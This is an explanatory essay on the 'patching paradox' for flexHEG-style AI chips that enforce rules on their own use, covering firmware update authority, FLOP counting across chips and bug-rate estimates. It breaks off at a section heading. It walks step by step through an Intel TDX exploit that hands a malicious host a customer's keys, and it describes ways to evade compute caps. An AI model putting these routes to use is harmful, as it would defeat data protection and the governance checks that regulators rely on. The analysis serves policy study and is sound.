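# The patching paradox: why richer rules on AI chips need more fixes, and what the fixes do to control over updates

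## What a rule-enforcing AI chip is made of

The patching paradox is an argument about AI chips that enforce rules on their own use. Roughly, the more kinds of rule such a chip can apply, the more code it needs, and the more bugs are found after sale. Someone then has to replace the code on chips that customers already own. But whoever can replace the code can also replace the rules, which is the power the designers set out to limit.

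The most detailed proposal for such a chip is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It is a design on paper, and no company sells one.

### Why anyone would want one

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators, and very few companies can make good ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that these chips attract regulators because large training runs draw enough power for outsiders to detect them, governments can deny people access to chips, and computation comes in countable units. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

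The European Union's AI Act already relies on such a count. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it puts extra duties on the developer of such a model. But regulators get the number from the developer, and Ansari found that none of the three jurisdictions examined, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, had an independent technical way to check it.

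Export controls have a similar gap. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions alone do not show officials where a chip went after its first buyer resold it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of these chips, announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the hardware is, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The company gave no start date, and the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks by law. An operating licence would go further, because the chip would run only while it held a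 signed, unexpired permission. An exporter could then stop a smuggled chip by not renewing its licence.

The most ambitious use is verifying agreements between governments. Two rival states might both want a cap on the size of training runs if each could be sure the other was keeping to it. Ordinary inspection would expose secrets, and no outside body has the trust of every major power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chip check the rule locally and release only the conclusion, for instance that a model took less than a stated number of FLOP to train.

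### The flexHEG design

David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, came up with the original concept. In *flexHEG*, a talk to other specialists, he listed what the hardware has to achieve. The owner must be able to trust that no later firmware can turn the chip into a tool for covert surveillance, and that only openly disclosed policies can restrict the machine, so there can be no hidden off-switch. The governing authority must be able to trust that the chip will block forbidden computations, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. All of this has to work on a computer with no outgoing connection.

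In the physical design, the AI chip and its memory sit inside a sealed box called the secure enclosure. The box also holds a much smaller processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and applies the rules. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out and encrypt whatever leaves the box. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open source so that parties that distrust each other can all audit it.

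Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prefer a version they call an interlock, which puts the guarantee processor directly on the only path into the AI chip. An owner could not send the chip a job that bypasses the processor. They think the most promising place for outside engineers to build it is the network card, which connects each AI chip to the rest of the data centre, since a data centre can swap that card without redesigning the chip.

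The enclosure protects both processors from physical attack. Sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls, detect drilling or probing. If they do, the enclosure wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip, for example by sending too much voltage through it. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. A cheaper enclosure would only show an inspector that someone had opened it. That might be enough for checking past behaviour, but not for guaranteeing future behaviour, because an owner could cut out the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably defeat today's best enclosures.

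The guarantee processor runs firmware, low-level code stored on the device, and accepts new firmware only with valid digital signatures, possibly from several parties. An owner could refuse to install a rule they dislike, so the design relies on expiry. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, the processor must install an update every three months or it blocks the AI chip. In one implementation that Petrie and Aarne describe, the chip needs a periodic licence, each licence names the oldest firmware version still allowed, and a secure clock on the device measures how long ago the last licence arrived. A remote "stop" command would not work as well, because the owner controls every cable into the building and could block the message. Davidad would like policy updates to be possible as often as every ten minutes in an emergency.

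Little of this exists as a complete system. Ansari rates on-chip metering of computation as needing research and development, and cites an estimate that chip firms would take 18 months to four years to build such mechanisms and the chips would take four more years to spread. Most chips already in data centres would keep running without these mechanisms. A team demonstrated an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024, and flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders that month. However, Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* found no active flexHEG projects when it was written. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that works from high-resolution measurements of the chip's power draw, which is very different from reading its instructions.

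The commercial parts are moving faster. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that the encryption features on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips. VentureBeat reported that by early 2026 Nvidia had announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that encrypts the links among all 72 of its AI chips. FlexHEG needs encrypted links, though Nvidia built them to protect customers' data, not to enforce rules.

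### Policy, engine, checker, key holders

For example, a chip that must block any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP is part of a system whose parts do different jobs, and talk of "updating the chip" tends to blur them together.

The *policy* is the rule that the chip enforces, here the ceiling of 10²⁶. It might take up a few bytes.

The *policy engine* is the code or circuit on the chip that reads the policy and applies it. In flexHEG it runs on the guarantee processor. It is far bigger than the policy because counting operations is complicated when a large run is spread over thousands of chips and no single chip can measure the total. In the method that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each guarantee processor keeps a log of every chip whose work has contributed to the data it now holds, with the number of operations that chip had done. When one chip sends data to another, it sends its log first. The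 receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log, and where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher number. The total number of operations in the log is the figure to compare with the ceiling.

The log's separate lines prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, though the two chips have done only 3,000 in total. A log covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data these chips exchange.

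Even a policy that consists of one number, the compute ceiling, needs code to prevent cheating. A developer could train up to the ceiling, save the half-finished model and feed it back in disguised as new training data. So the engine must either require an auditor's signature on outside data or hold the data back for some months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in instalments of 10²⁶.

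The *signature checker* determines whether the chip will install an update. Petrie and Aarne give a version that takes under twenty lines of code, not counting comments and the cryptographic library. It computes a hash of the new firmware (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), skips signatures from unknown parties and repeat signatures from the same party, and accepts the firmware if enough valid signatures remain, without examining what the firmware does.

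The *key holders* are people and institutions outside the chip. An approver is a party whose signature counts towards authorising an update, and may be the manufacturer, a regulator, or one of a group of governments. Update authority is the power to replace the policy or the engine on chips already sold, and it is held through signing keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents through signed computing budgets, treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority, regardless of the organisation chart.

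An update can change any part on the chip without changing the others, for example by raising the ceiling to 10²⁷ or repairing the engine's arithmetic. In Petrie and Aarne's design, it can also change the list of approvers that the checker accepts. Davidad wants the same ability, so that a scheme begun by one or a few governments could later be shared more widely without new hardware.

Engines also differ in expressiveness, the range of rules they can apply without being replaced. The smallest, a licence check, only tests whether the chip holds a valid permission. James Petrie's proposal in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) builds thousands of these checks into the chip's circuits. Ansari reports fewer than 40,000 transistors for each, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100 chip, or half a per cent. A threshold checker does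 the counting just described and compares the result with a limit. A general rule engine would accept many kinds of rules, such as one that requires a standard safety test at intervals during training and halts the run if the model scores above some level of capability.

### Where the logic sits, and who can change it

An engineer can put each of these parts in one of several places on the chip, and that choice determines who can change the part after the chip leaves the factory.

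| Where the logic or data sits | How it gets there | Who can change it after sale | In the 10²⁶ case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The factory etches them into the silicon | Nobody, short of making a new chip | Hardware that verifies signatures |
| Mask ROM | The factory sets the memory's contents as it makes the chip | Nobody, short of making a new chip | The first start-up code; perhaps the approvers' public keys |
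| One-time fuses | An electric pulse switches each bit, in the factory or later | Whoever can trigger the pulse, once per bit and never back | The lowest firmware version the chip will run |
| Rewritable firmware | The chip stores a signed file in ordinary rewritable memory | The key holders | The policy engine and the ceiling itself |
| Software | The owner installs it | The owner | The training program |

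A public key lets a chip check signatures but not make them, so it need not be secret. If the key is stored in mask ROM, though, no later update can remove an approver whose private key has leaked, or add a new approver, unless the designers planned for that.

*Secure boot* is a start-up process in which each stage checks the next stage's signature before running it. The first stage is code in mask ROM, which the chip runs without any check. In the running example, secure boot keeps the owner from substituting an engine that always reports zero FLOP. NVIDIA already documents secure boot on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.

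Secure boot alone still accepts old firmware, because the old signature remains valid. *Rollback protection* uses a stored version counter, often made of fuses, to stop the chip from returning to older firmware. Without it, an owner who knew of a counting bug in version 3 could reinstall that version after version 4 fixed the bug.

*Attestation* is a chip's signed statement of its hardware and the firmware it is running. The chip signs with a private key that stays inside the enclosure, which is why the tamper response wipes the keys. A foreign government could use attestation to confirm that a set of chips runs version 4 with a ceiling of 10²⁶ without learning anything about the models on them.

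The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and code that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the training cap, it includes the start-up code, the signature checker, the policy engine, the clock, the tamper sensors and whatever supplies the raw FLOP counts. The source of those counts could be large. The H100 already has counters for its own operations, but Nvidia made them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari judges them the weakest basis for enforcement against a determined cheat. Petrie and Aarne would rather have the guarantee processor recompute a random sample of the AI chip's results, so that much less of the AI chip has to be trusted.

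A chip can also be compromised during manufacture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify that a chip matches its published design. The survey concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who might alter the silicon invisibly or swap one die for another inside the package. No firmware update can repair a chip altered in these ways. The paper's own design therefore taps the cables in and out of the data centre and leaves the AI chips alone, so that each side can check the other's equipment and neither has to trust a processor the other built.

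## The argument, premise by premise

The designers of flexHEG wanted chips that could apply many kinds of rule so that officials would have less to decide. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), describes certified firmware that checks a flexible set of rules, which several parties would choose together. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) adds that those parties would sign every update, to guarantee that chips receive only the restrictions they agreed on.

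Petrie and colleagues explain that a ruleset is generally the same for everyone, so whoever sets it cannot easily turn it against one company. A regulator who issues operating licences, by contrast, can refuse one to a particular company. In davidad's original vision, the chips would check every rule themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were.

The patching paradox is an argument that this choice partly defeats its own purpose. It has six premises:

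1. An engine that can express more rules needs more trusted code.
2. More trusted code ships with more exploitable flaws.
3. Someone must fix a known flaw while the chips are in service, because one flaw can void the guarantee across the whole fleet.
4. Fixing the flaw takes a power to replace the enforcing logic.
5. Whoever can replace the logic can change the rules.
6. The more often people use that power, the looser the limits on it become.

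The conclusion is that when designers choose an expressive engine so that rules decide instead of officials, the officials (here, the approvers) end up using their power more often and under weaker limits.

Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors make several of these points in different places but never connect them. This argument combines their work with other people's. None of them states premise 6, that limits loosen with use, and it has the least support.

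### Three engines to test it on

Three imaginary policy engines make the premises easier to check. Their sizes are round numbers for illustration and do not come from any product.

The licence check has 1,000 lines of code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another. In the circuit version in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, an allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. This is enough to make a stolen chip useless. But a licence check cannot distinguish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run from a weather simulation, so a person has to apply any rule about training when deciding whether to issue the licence.

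The *threshold checker* has 10,000 lines of code. It merges logs from thousands of chips and compares the total with a ceiling. With small additions, it could also cap the number of linked chips. It cannot measure what a model can do, and a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

The *general rule engine* has 200,000 lines. It needs a record of which operations the chips performed on which data, not just the number of operations. With that record, it could require a safety test at intervals during training, or let a model run only with certain safeguards in place. But it could not detect everything. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips searching a program for security holes, where the computation is the same whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them. They also note that a developer could build one system out of several separately trained networks,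 each under the limit, and the chips would have no straightforward way to detect the connection.

### From more rules to more flaws

The best evidence for premise 1, that more rules need more code, comes from estimates of labour. Petrie and Aarne estimate that basic automated checks would take about 4 person-years and more sophisticated ones 10 or more. Both would rely on the detailed record of operations, and a language for writing that record, with a system to check it, would take about 20 person-years more. The record also requires work that a simple count doesn't. They estimate that 100,000 chips working on one job would add a gigabyte to it every second, too much for each device to keep a full copy, so the engine would need more code to analyse it in pieces across many chips. Person-years are only a rough guide to the amount of trusted code, though, since some of the tools could run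 outside the trusted computing base.

One possible objection is that a general engine could be quite short, because programmers can write a compact interpreter, a program that carries out rules written in a small language, and then send each new rule as data. But the rules are then programs too, and a mistake in one of them can void the guarantee just as a mistake in the engine can. Petrie and colleagues see a related difficulty in designing such a language, which has to be general enough to be useful yet simple enough for people to work out which rules would amount to a backdoor or a kill switch.

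Premise 2 is that more code means more flaws. Petrie and Aarne favour simple components partly because these give attackers less to work on. Ansari points to SGX as a warning. SGX is Intel's technology for isolating sensitive code inside a processor, and researchers broke it repeatedly with attacks such as Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. These attacks show that even an experienced company struggles to make such protection hold. They are weak evidence for premise 2, however, because they relied on side channels and induced hardware faults, which have little to do with how much code SGX has.

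Premise 3 is that flaws must be fixed quickly. Chips in a fleet run the same firmware, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the worst case. One state secretly finds a flaw, uses it to free its own chips from the rules, and then refuses to sign any further update, leaving it the only party the rules do not bind. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make key states reject a chip-enforced agreement.

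Fixes are less urgent when the chips only report what they have done and do not block anything. Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can then make up for a flaw for a while, and a state that catches another cheating can respond at once by leaving the agreement. Small engines offer another way to make fixes less urgent. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting several different designs of the licence check on each chip, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to get past the others.

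### From a fix to a change of rules

Premise 4 is that fixing the logic requires the power to replace it. This is easiest to see in designs that give up some of that power. One is a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of permissions that is guaranteed in advance and applies when a chip's update expires. Petrie and colleagues concede that nobody could reliably fix bugs in it later. Another is a ratchet, which allows only updates that loosen the rules. The simplest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, since owners will install only those that benefit them. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the drawback in a footnote, which notes that if the original firmware fails to block something it should have blocked, nobody can make owners install the repair.

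The remaining option is to replace the hardware. Ansari notes that this is already necessary when a cryptographic method built into circuits becomes obsolete. But replacement is slow, and Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches.

Premise 5 follows because the signature checker counts signatures and does not examine what the new firmware does. Petrie and Aarne suggest a partial separation, in which changing one parameter within a set range needs fewer signatures than changing the whole system. Approvers could then raise the ceiling from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ with fewer signatures, but to repair an arithmetic error in the engine they would need the larger number, which is also enough to rewrite any rule and even the list of approvers.

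Some people find this power attractive. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) asked whether governments could deploy new export regulations "through a simple software update". Petrie and colleagues are warier, noting that whoever sets the rules can very cheaply exert great power over how people use the chips.

### Three reasons for an update

A fix is an update meant to make the chip enforce what the parties already agreed, while a rule change is an update meant to alter what they agreed. Approvers may have three reasons for an update, and not all of them clearly make it a fix or a rule change.

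The simplest reason for a patch is a *coding error*. Suppose the threshold checker merges two logs and, when a chip appears in both, keeps the lower count instead of the higher one the design calls for. The total comes out too low, so the checker allows a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Everyone agrees on what the chip should have done, so correcting the code counts as a fix.

Another reason is a *gap in the written rule*, where the engine does exactly what the rule requires but the rule misses something. Ansari lists loopholes that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos found in compute thresholds. For example, a developer can enlarge a model after its training run has finished below the limit, or use the extra computation later, when the model is answering questions. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that it is unclear whether computation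 from auxiliary processes should count towards a model's total. If an update started counting it, a government that had always assumed it counted would call the update a fix, while a government that had planned its training runs around leaving it out would call it a rule change.

The last reason is *changed circumstances*. According to Ansari, the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months, which means tenfold growth in roughly 20 months. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling may also need to be lowered, because better algorithms could make a run below it dangerous. In both cases the approvers are changing what they agreed, even if nobody made a mistake.

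Aarne and Petrie group these reasons together. They write that as AI develops or people discover bugs, the firmware will probably need patches just to keep implementing "the spirit of the rules". That is a reasonable aim, but in this design the approvers decide what the spirit of the rules is.

The three reasons also show a gap in the argument. The six premises cover the updates that expressiveness adds but not the ones it makes smaller. If governments decide to require safety tests during training, the owner of a threshold checker needs a whole new engine, but the owner of a general rule engine may need only a short new policy. Approvers have to sign either one, but the policy gives them much less code to review. So the conclusion holds only if the larger engine's extra coding errors cause more code to be replaced than its flexibility saves from replacement.

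### Five ways for the power to widen

Premise 6 and the conclusion both depend on the idea that the approvers' power widens. It can do so in five senses:

- *More often*: they replace firmware every month, say, and not once a year.
- *Over more code*: each update can alter a whole engine, where it once altered a single number.
- *Faster*: days pass between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of new code, where months used to pass.
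- *With less scrutiny*: fewer independent people read the new code, or they read it less carefully.
- *With fewer signers*: a majority of approvers can authorise what once needed all of them.

Update frequency and the amount of code show how much the approvers use their power. Both can grow without any limit loosening, since monthly updates to 200,000 lines could still need every approver's signature and a thorough review. The limits on that power are delay, scrutiny and the number of signers, so the argument needs premise 6 to connect heavier use to weaker limits.

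A rough calculation shows why it might happen. If a careful reviewer reads 100 lines an hour, the licence check takes 10 hours to read, the threshold checker 100, and the general rule engine 2,000, which is about a year's work for one person. An approver who wanted to reread the whole engine every month would need twelve full-time reviewers. Reading only the changed lines would be far quicker, but the reviewer would have to trust that a small change had no effects elsewhere.

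Aarne and Petrie come closest to providing evidence. They suggest that the earliest firmware expire after perhaps a month so that approvers can patch bugs quickly. In their basic design, every approver must sign each new update, and they acknowledge that more approvers would take longer to agree, which could be a problem when AI is developing quickly. This creates pressure to approve updates quickly and to use fewer signers, but they do not claim that approvers will give in to it.

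The limits might not loosen with use. Aarne and Petrie expect the firmware to stabilise, after which updates could become rarer. Reviewers who see the same code every month may also get better at reading it. And the chip enforces the number of signatures, so if every approver must sign, they would all have to sign any update that lowers the number. But the chip doesn't enforce scrutiny, and it will install an update even if an approver in a hurry signed code that nobody on its staff had read. If the limits do loosen with use, scrutiny will probably weaken first.

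### A tension, not a contradiction

A chip could conceivably have both an expressive engine and tight limits on updates, because an engine without flaws would never need a fix. The paradox is therefore not a strict contradiction. Davidad's original vision assumed bug-free software and an enclosure that nobody could break into, which Petrie and colleagues judged infeasible, at least for early versions. The premises about code size, flaws and loosening limits describe tendencies that good engineering or strict institutions might resist. They support the conclusion that, other things being equal, a more expressive engine makes tight limits harder to maintain.

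Officials also do not necessarily have less power over a simpler chip, because the issuer of licences repeatedly decides whether it may run. A calculation in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes two licences a day for each security block. Replacing the general rule engine with a licence check would reduce the need for updates but bring back the case-by-case decisions that rules were meant to replace.

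Expressiveness is also separate from updatability, which is whether anyone can replace the engine after sale. Designers can combine the two in four ways:

| | Simple engine | Expressive engine |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed at manufacture** | Off-switch circuits that check licences against keys in mask ROM | A permanent bottom layer of firmware that reads a rule language and rejects forbidden rules |
| **Replaceable by signed update** | A firmware off-switch on security hardware that chips already have | The current flexHEG design |

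The paradox applies most strongly to flexHEG, which is both expressive and replaceable. Premises 4 and 5 don't apply to fixed logic, since nobody can replace it, but its flaws are permanent. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", but the company is objecting to having the mechanism at all, even one that works perfectly.

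The permanent bottom layer is part of the original flexHEG vision and is meant to stop later rules from, for example, forcing chips to report back to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think it would be quite difficult to get such firmware perfectly right the first time. Even if someone managed it and the code never needed fixing, the approvers could still send new rules in the language the firmware reads. The more that language could express, the more they could do to chip owners without changing the code.

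## How richer rules lead to more bugs and more fixes

The first two premises of the paradox are that richer rules need more code and that more code means more exploitable flaws. Nobody has built a full flexHEG engine, so the evidence for both comes from its design, similar products and long-term studies of other software.

### Where the extra code goes

An engine has five main jobs, and most of them grow as the rules get richer.

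| Job | Licence check | Threshold checker | General rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing (reading incoming data) | A licence in a fixed format | Logs attached to messages from other chips | Descriptions of whole computations |
| Measuring the work | Counts down from an allowance | Counts operations | Records which operations ran on which data, and spot-checks results |
| Tracking many chips | Nothing to do | Merges the logs | Analyses a shared record in pieces |
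| Keeping time | Nothing to do, if the allowance runs on operations | Holds outside data back for months | Also checks that tests happened on schedule |
| Cryptography | Verifies a signature | Also encrypts links between chips and signs the final count | The same, for more kinds of statement |

The amount of parsing grows because developers describe their computations in many ways. Petrie and Aarne name eleven existing frameworks and formats, including PyTorch and JAX, that a common description language could build on. They also want tools to translate the AI chip's own programs into that language.

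The engine then has to confirm that the descriptions are true. To recompute a sample of the results, the guarantee processor would need roughly 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, and checking at the wrong moment could create a vulnerability. Where no exact test exists, Petrie and Aarne suggest using a classifier, or even a language model running on site, to read the logs and judge whether the work complies. They expect people to update it as AI improves and to run the new version over old logs to look for past cheating. So their plan includes regularly replacing the checks for some of the richest rules, even if nobody finds a bug.

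Timekeeping is harder when the chip's owner may try to cheat. A chip could count its working cycles instead of using a secure clock, but the owner could then leave it idle and save up permitted time. The engine might need usage reports to prevent that.

Cryptography is also easy to get wrong. The encryption method that Petrie and Aarne propose, AES-GCM, needs a new number for each message, and repeating one could let an attacker work out the key. To save effort, each sending chip in their design uses the same key for every chip that receives its data. Someone who breaks into one receiver could therefore forge messages from all the chips that send to it. They propose adding an occasional extra signature to prevent this, which needs more code.

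### Counting operations across many chips

The FLOP counter shows how a simple rule comes to need special cases. If each chip keeps only a running total, the double counting between chips A and B in the earlier example grows with each message. A's total is 5,000 after the two chips have done 3,000 operations. If A sends that total back, B adds it to its own 3,000 and gets 8,000. One more message takes A to 13,000, although neither chip has done any more work. Repeated messages like these would soon push a legal run to the ceiling.

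The log with a separate line for each chip cures this, but Petrie and Aarne then have to deal with several other problems:

- *Left-over data.* Results from an earlier run could still be in memory, so every chip switches off for long enough to lose them. Its guarantee processor then starts a new session with the count at zero.
- *Long messages.* The log travels ahead of the data. While a long message is still going out, the chip could do more work and slip the results into the end of it. The processor therefore adds an allowance to its count beforehand, and it stops the message if the chip exceeds the allowance.
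- *Data from outside.* The log records the hash and size of whatever enters the cluster. Small unexplained amounts can come in without an audit, but the engine has to keep a running total so that they do not add up to a large one.
- *Results that leave.* Each carries a signed copy of the full log, so that a developer can combine two results later without counting shared chips twice.

The method may still miss work that produces messages a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning. It also assumes that each processor already has a good count of its own chip's operations.

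The chip's owner will want a fix when an overcount stops lawful work, and the other parties to the agreement will want one when an undercount lets a forbidden run through.

### What one new feature cost Intel

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) provide the closest thing to a measurement of premise 1. TDX uses a trusted firmware module to protect a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others) from the cloud company that owns the hardware. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would also have to resist attacks by the owner of the machine it runs on.

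Version 1.0 provided the basic isolation. Version 1.5 added several features, chiefly live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another computer without shutting it down. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* that version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the module, of which 8,034 define settings and tables. According to Kodalapura, an Intel security researcher, version 2.0 adds secure connections to devices such as AI accelerators.

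Outside experts have reviewed this code three times, each time with Intel's help. Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud found ten vulnerabilities in version 1.0 before its release. A joint team then spent four months on version 1.5, as Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024) describe in their *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*. The team tried 29 lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, four of them in live migration. Google's reviewers went back to version 1.5 in mid-2025 and found five more. The worst gave a malicious cloud host complete control over a customer's machine, in four steps:

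1. The host starts to import the customer's machine. The firmware copies in its settings and checks each one as it arrives, including a flag that keeps debug mode off. In debug mode, the host can read everything inside the machine.
2. The host interrupts the import. The firmware saves its place and hands back control, but it leaves no sign for its other functions that an import is under way.
3. The host calls the ordinary function for creating a new machine, asks for debug mode and includes a deliberately invalid setting. The function turns debug mode on, reaches the invalid setting and stops with an error, without turning debug mode off again.
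4. The host resumes the import. The firmware does not recheck the settings, and the host can now read the key that protects the customer's data.

The faulty error handling in step 3 became dangerous when a second way to create a machine was added, because the two ways could overlap. With only one way, the fault would have mattered much less. If any two features can interact like this, five features give 10 pairs to check and ten features give 45, so the work of checking can grow faster than the code.

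A fix can also leave a related gap open. After the 2024 review, Intel made the firmware check that the owner of any machine arriving by migration had allowed it to migrate. The 2025 attack changed the settings after the machine had passed such checks.

At least seven of the eleven flaws from the two reviews of version 1.5 concern migration. That is 0.2 flaws per 1,000 lines added in version 1.5, and later reviewers may find more.

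### How many fixes to expect

A simple formula turns code size into a number of fixes. Suppose a chip ships with *N* exploitable flaws, and that people find each one at a steady rate of *r* a year. Over *t* years of service:

expected fixes = *N* × (1 − e^(−*r* × *t*))

The term e^(−*r* × *t*) is the chance that a given flaw is still hidden after *t* years. For example, if code has 0.5 flaws per 1,000 lines and the discovery rate *r* is 10% a year, the chance after five years of service is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. People would therefore find about 39% of the flaws in five years, or about 0.2 per 1,000 lines.

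| | Licence check | Threshold checker | General rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Flaws when sold | 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
| Fixes in five years, at 10% a year | 0.2 | 2 | 39 |
| Fixes in five years, at 30% a year | 0.4 | 4 | 78 |

Most fleets with the licence check would never need a fix, while the general rule engine would need one about every six or seven weeks. Tripling the discovery rate only doubles the number of fixes, because fewer flaws are left to find. The ratio of fixes between the engines depends only on their size.

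### How good the assumed numbers are

The density of 0.5 flaws per 1,000 lines is the least certain assumption, because published figures vary widely. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied 7.5 years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each of 140 reported vulnerabilities to the version that introduced it. The average was 0.0066 reported vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about a thirtieth of the 0.2 that the formula predicts people would find in five years.

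At the other extreme, Google's Android team has historically found about one vulnerability per 1,000 lines of C and C++ code, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). That figure covers only memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch.

A rule engine's rate of reported flaws would probably be closer to TDX's than to OpenBSD's. The OpenBSD count covers a lot of code that few attackers care about, and it treats some groups of related flaws as one. New code in version 2.4, which added encryption and key-exchange software, had 0.033 reported flaws per 1,000 lines, the highest rate of any version. Ozment and Schechter suggest that security code attracts more people looking for holes. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied a decade of vulnerabilities and found that factors outside the software affect the rate of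 discovery much more than the software's quality does. A rule engine on AI chips would interest intelligence agencies, which can spend a lot of time and money looking for flaws.

The OpenBSD data also weaken the simplest form of premise 2, that flaws rise with lines of code. Across the eight versions old enough to compare, Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the amount of code changed and the number of flaws it introduced (coefficient 0.53, p = 0.18). Version 2.9 changed 2.2 million lines and introduced four known flaws, while version 2.4 changed 0.4 million and introduced fourteen. Eight versions are too few to rule out a link, and some of version 2.9's apparent size came from renamed files. The kind of code clearly matters too. In a longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found almost ten times as many flaws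 per line in Firefox as in OpenBSD. Size is a fairer guide for the three example engines, since they all do the same sort of security work.

Ozment and Schechter estimate that people found 67.6% of OpenBSD's original flaws in 7.5 years. That is about 15% a year in the formula, which would give the three engines 0.3, 2.6 and 53 fixes. They also cite an earlier study by Rescorla, in which the half-lives of flaws ran from 10 months to 3.5 years, or roughly 20% to 80% a year. But in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for long periods. No figure is clearly right for a rule engine, so 10% is best read as a slow case and 30% as a plausible fast one.

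The shape of the curve is also doubtful. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball explain why large systems do not follow a single exponential. Each bug follows its own exponential, but some bugs show up easily and others need a rare input. Testing removes the easy ones first, so the failure rate of the whole system after *t* tests falls only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant. This fits old measurements of IBM's mainframe software. With steady testing, a system that needed ten fixes in its second year would need ten more over the next two years, and another ten over the four years after that.

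OpenBSD behaved more like this. An exponential model did not fit, and the only model that did has a long tail. Under that model, the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days at the start of the study to 42 days at the end. Under an exponential curve with the same share of flaws found, the gap would have reached about 60 days. So the formula probably understates how many fixes a chip needs late in its life.

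Faulty repairs increase the number of fixes needed. Brady and colleagues mention a version of the theory in which only 85% of corrections remove a bug. If every failed repair needs another attempt, the number of fixes rises by 18%, from 39 to 46 for the general engine. Repairs can also introduce new flaws, though perhaps not many. If each of the 39 fixes changed 100 lines and the new lines were as flawed as the old ones, the fixes would add about two flaws.

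### AI that finds bugs

The higher rate of 30% matters more now that AI can search for flaws. In the 2025 review of TDX, Swidowski and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to analyse the code and another AI tool to navigate Intel's specifications. In one case, Gemini and the human reviewers independently found the same bug, in a debugging feature that Intel never includes in the product. Two conventional analysis tools found little. Models have become far better at working with code since mid-2025, so this review is a poor guide to what a state could do with AI today.

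AI could also reduce the number of fixes if designers use it before they sell the chips. If it removed nine in ten flaws before sale, and people then found 30% of the remaining flaws each year, the general engine would start with 10 flaws and need about 8 fixes, while the threshold checker would need 0.4. But the chips may be in service for years, and better AI may find flaws two years after sale that the designers' AI missed.

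### What formal proof can and cannot do

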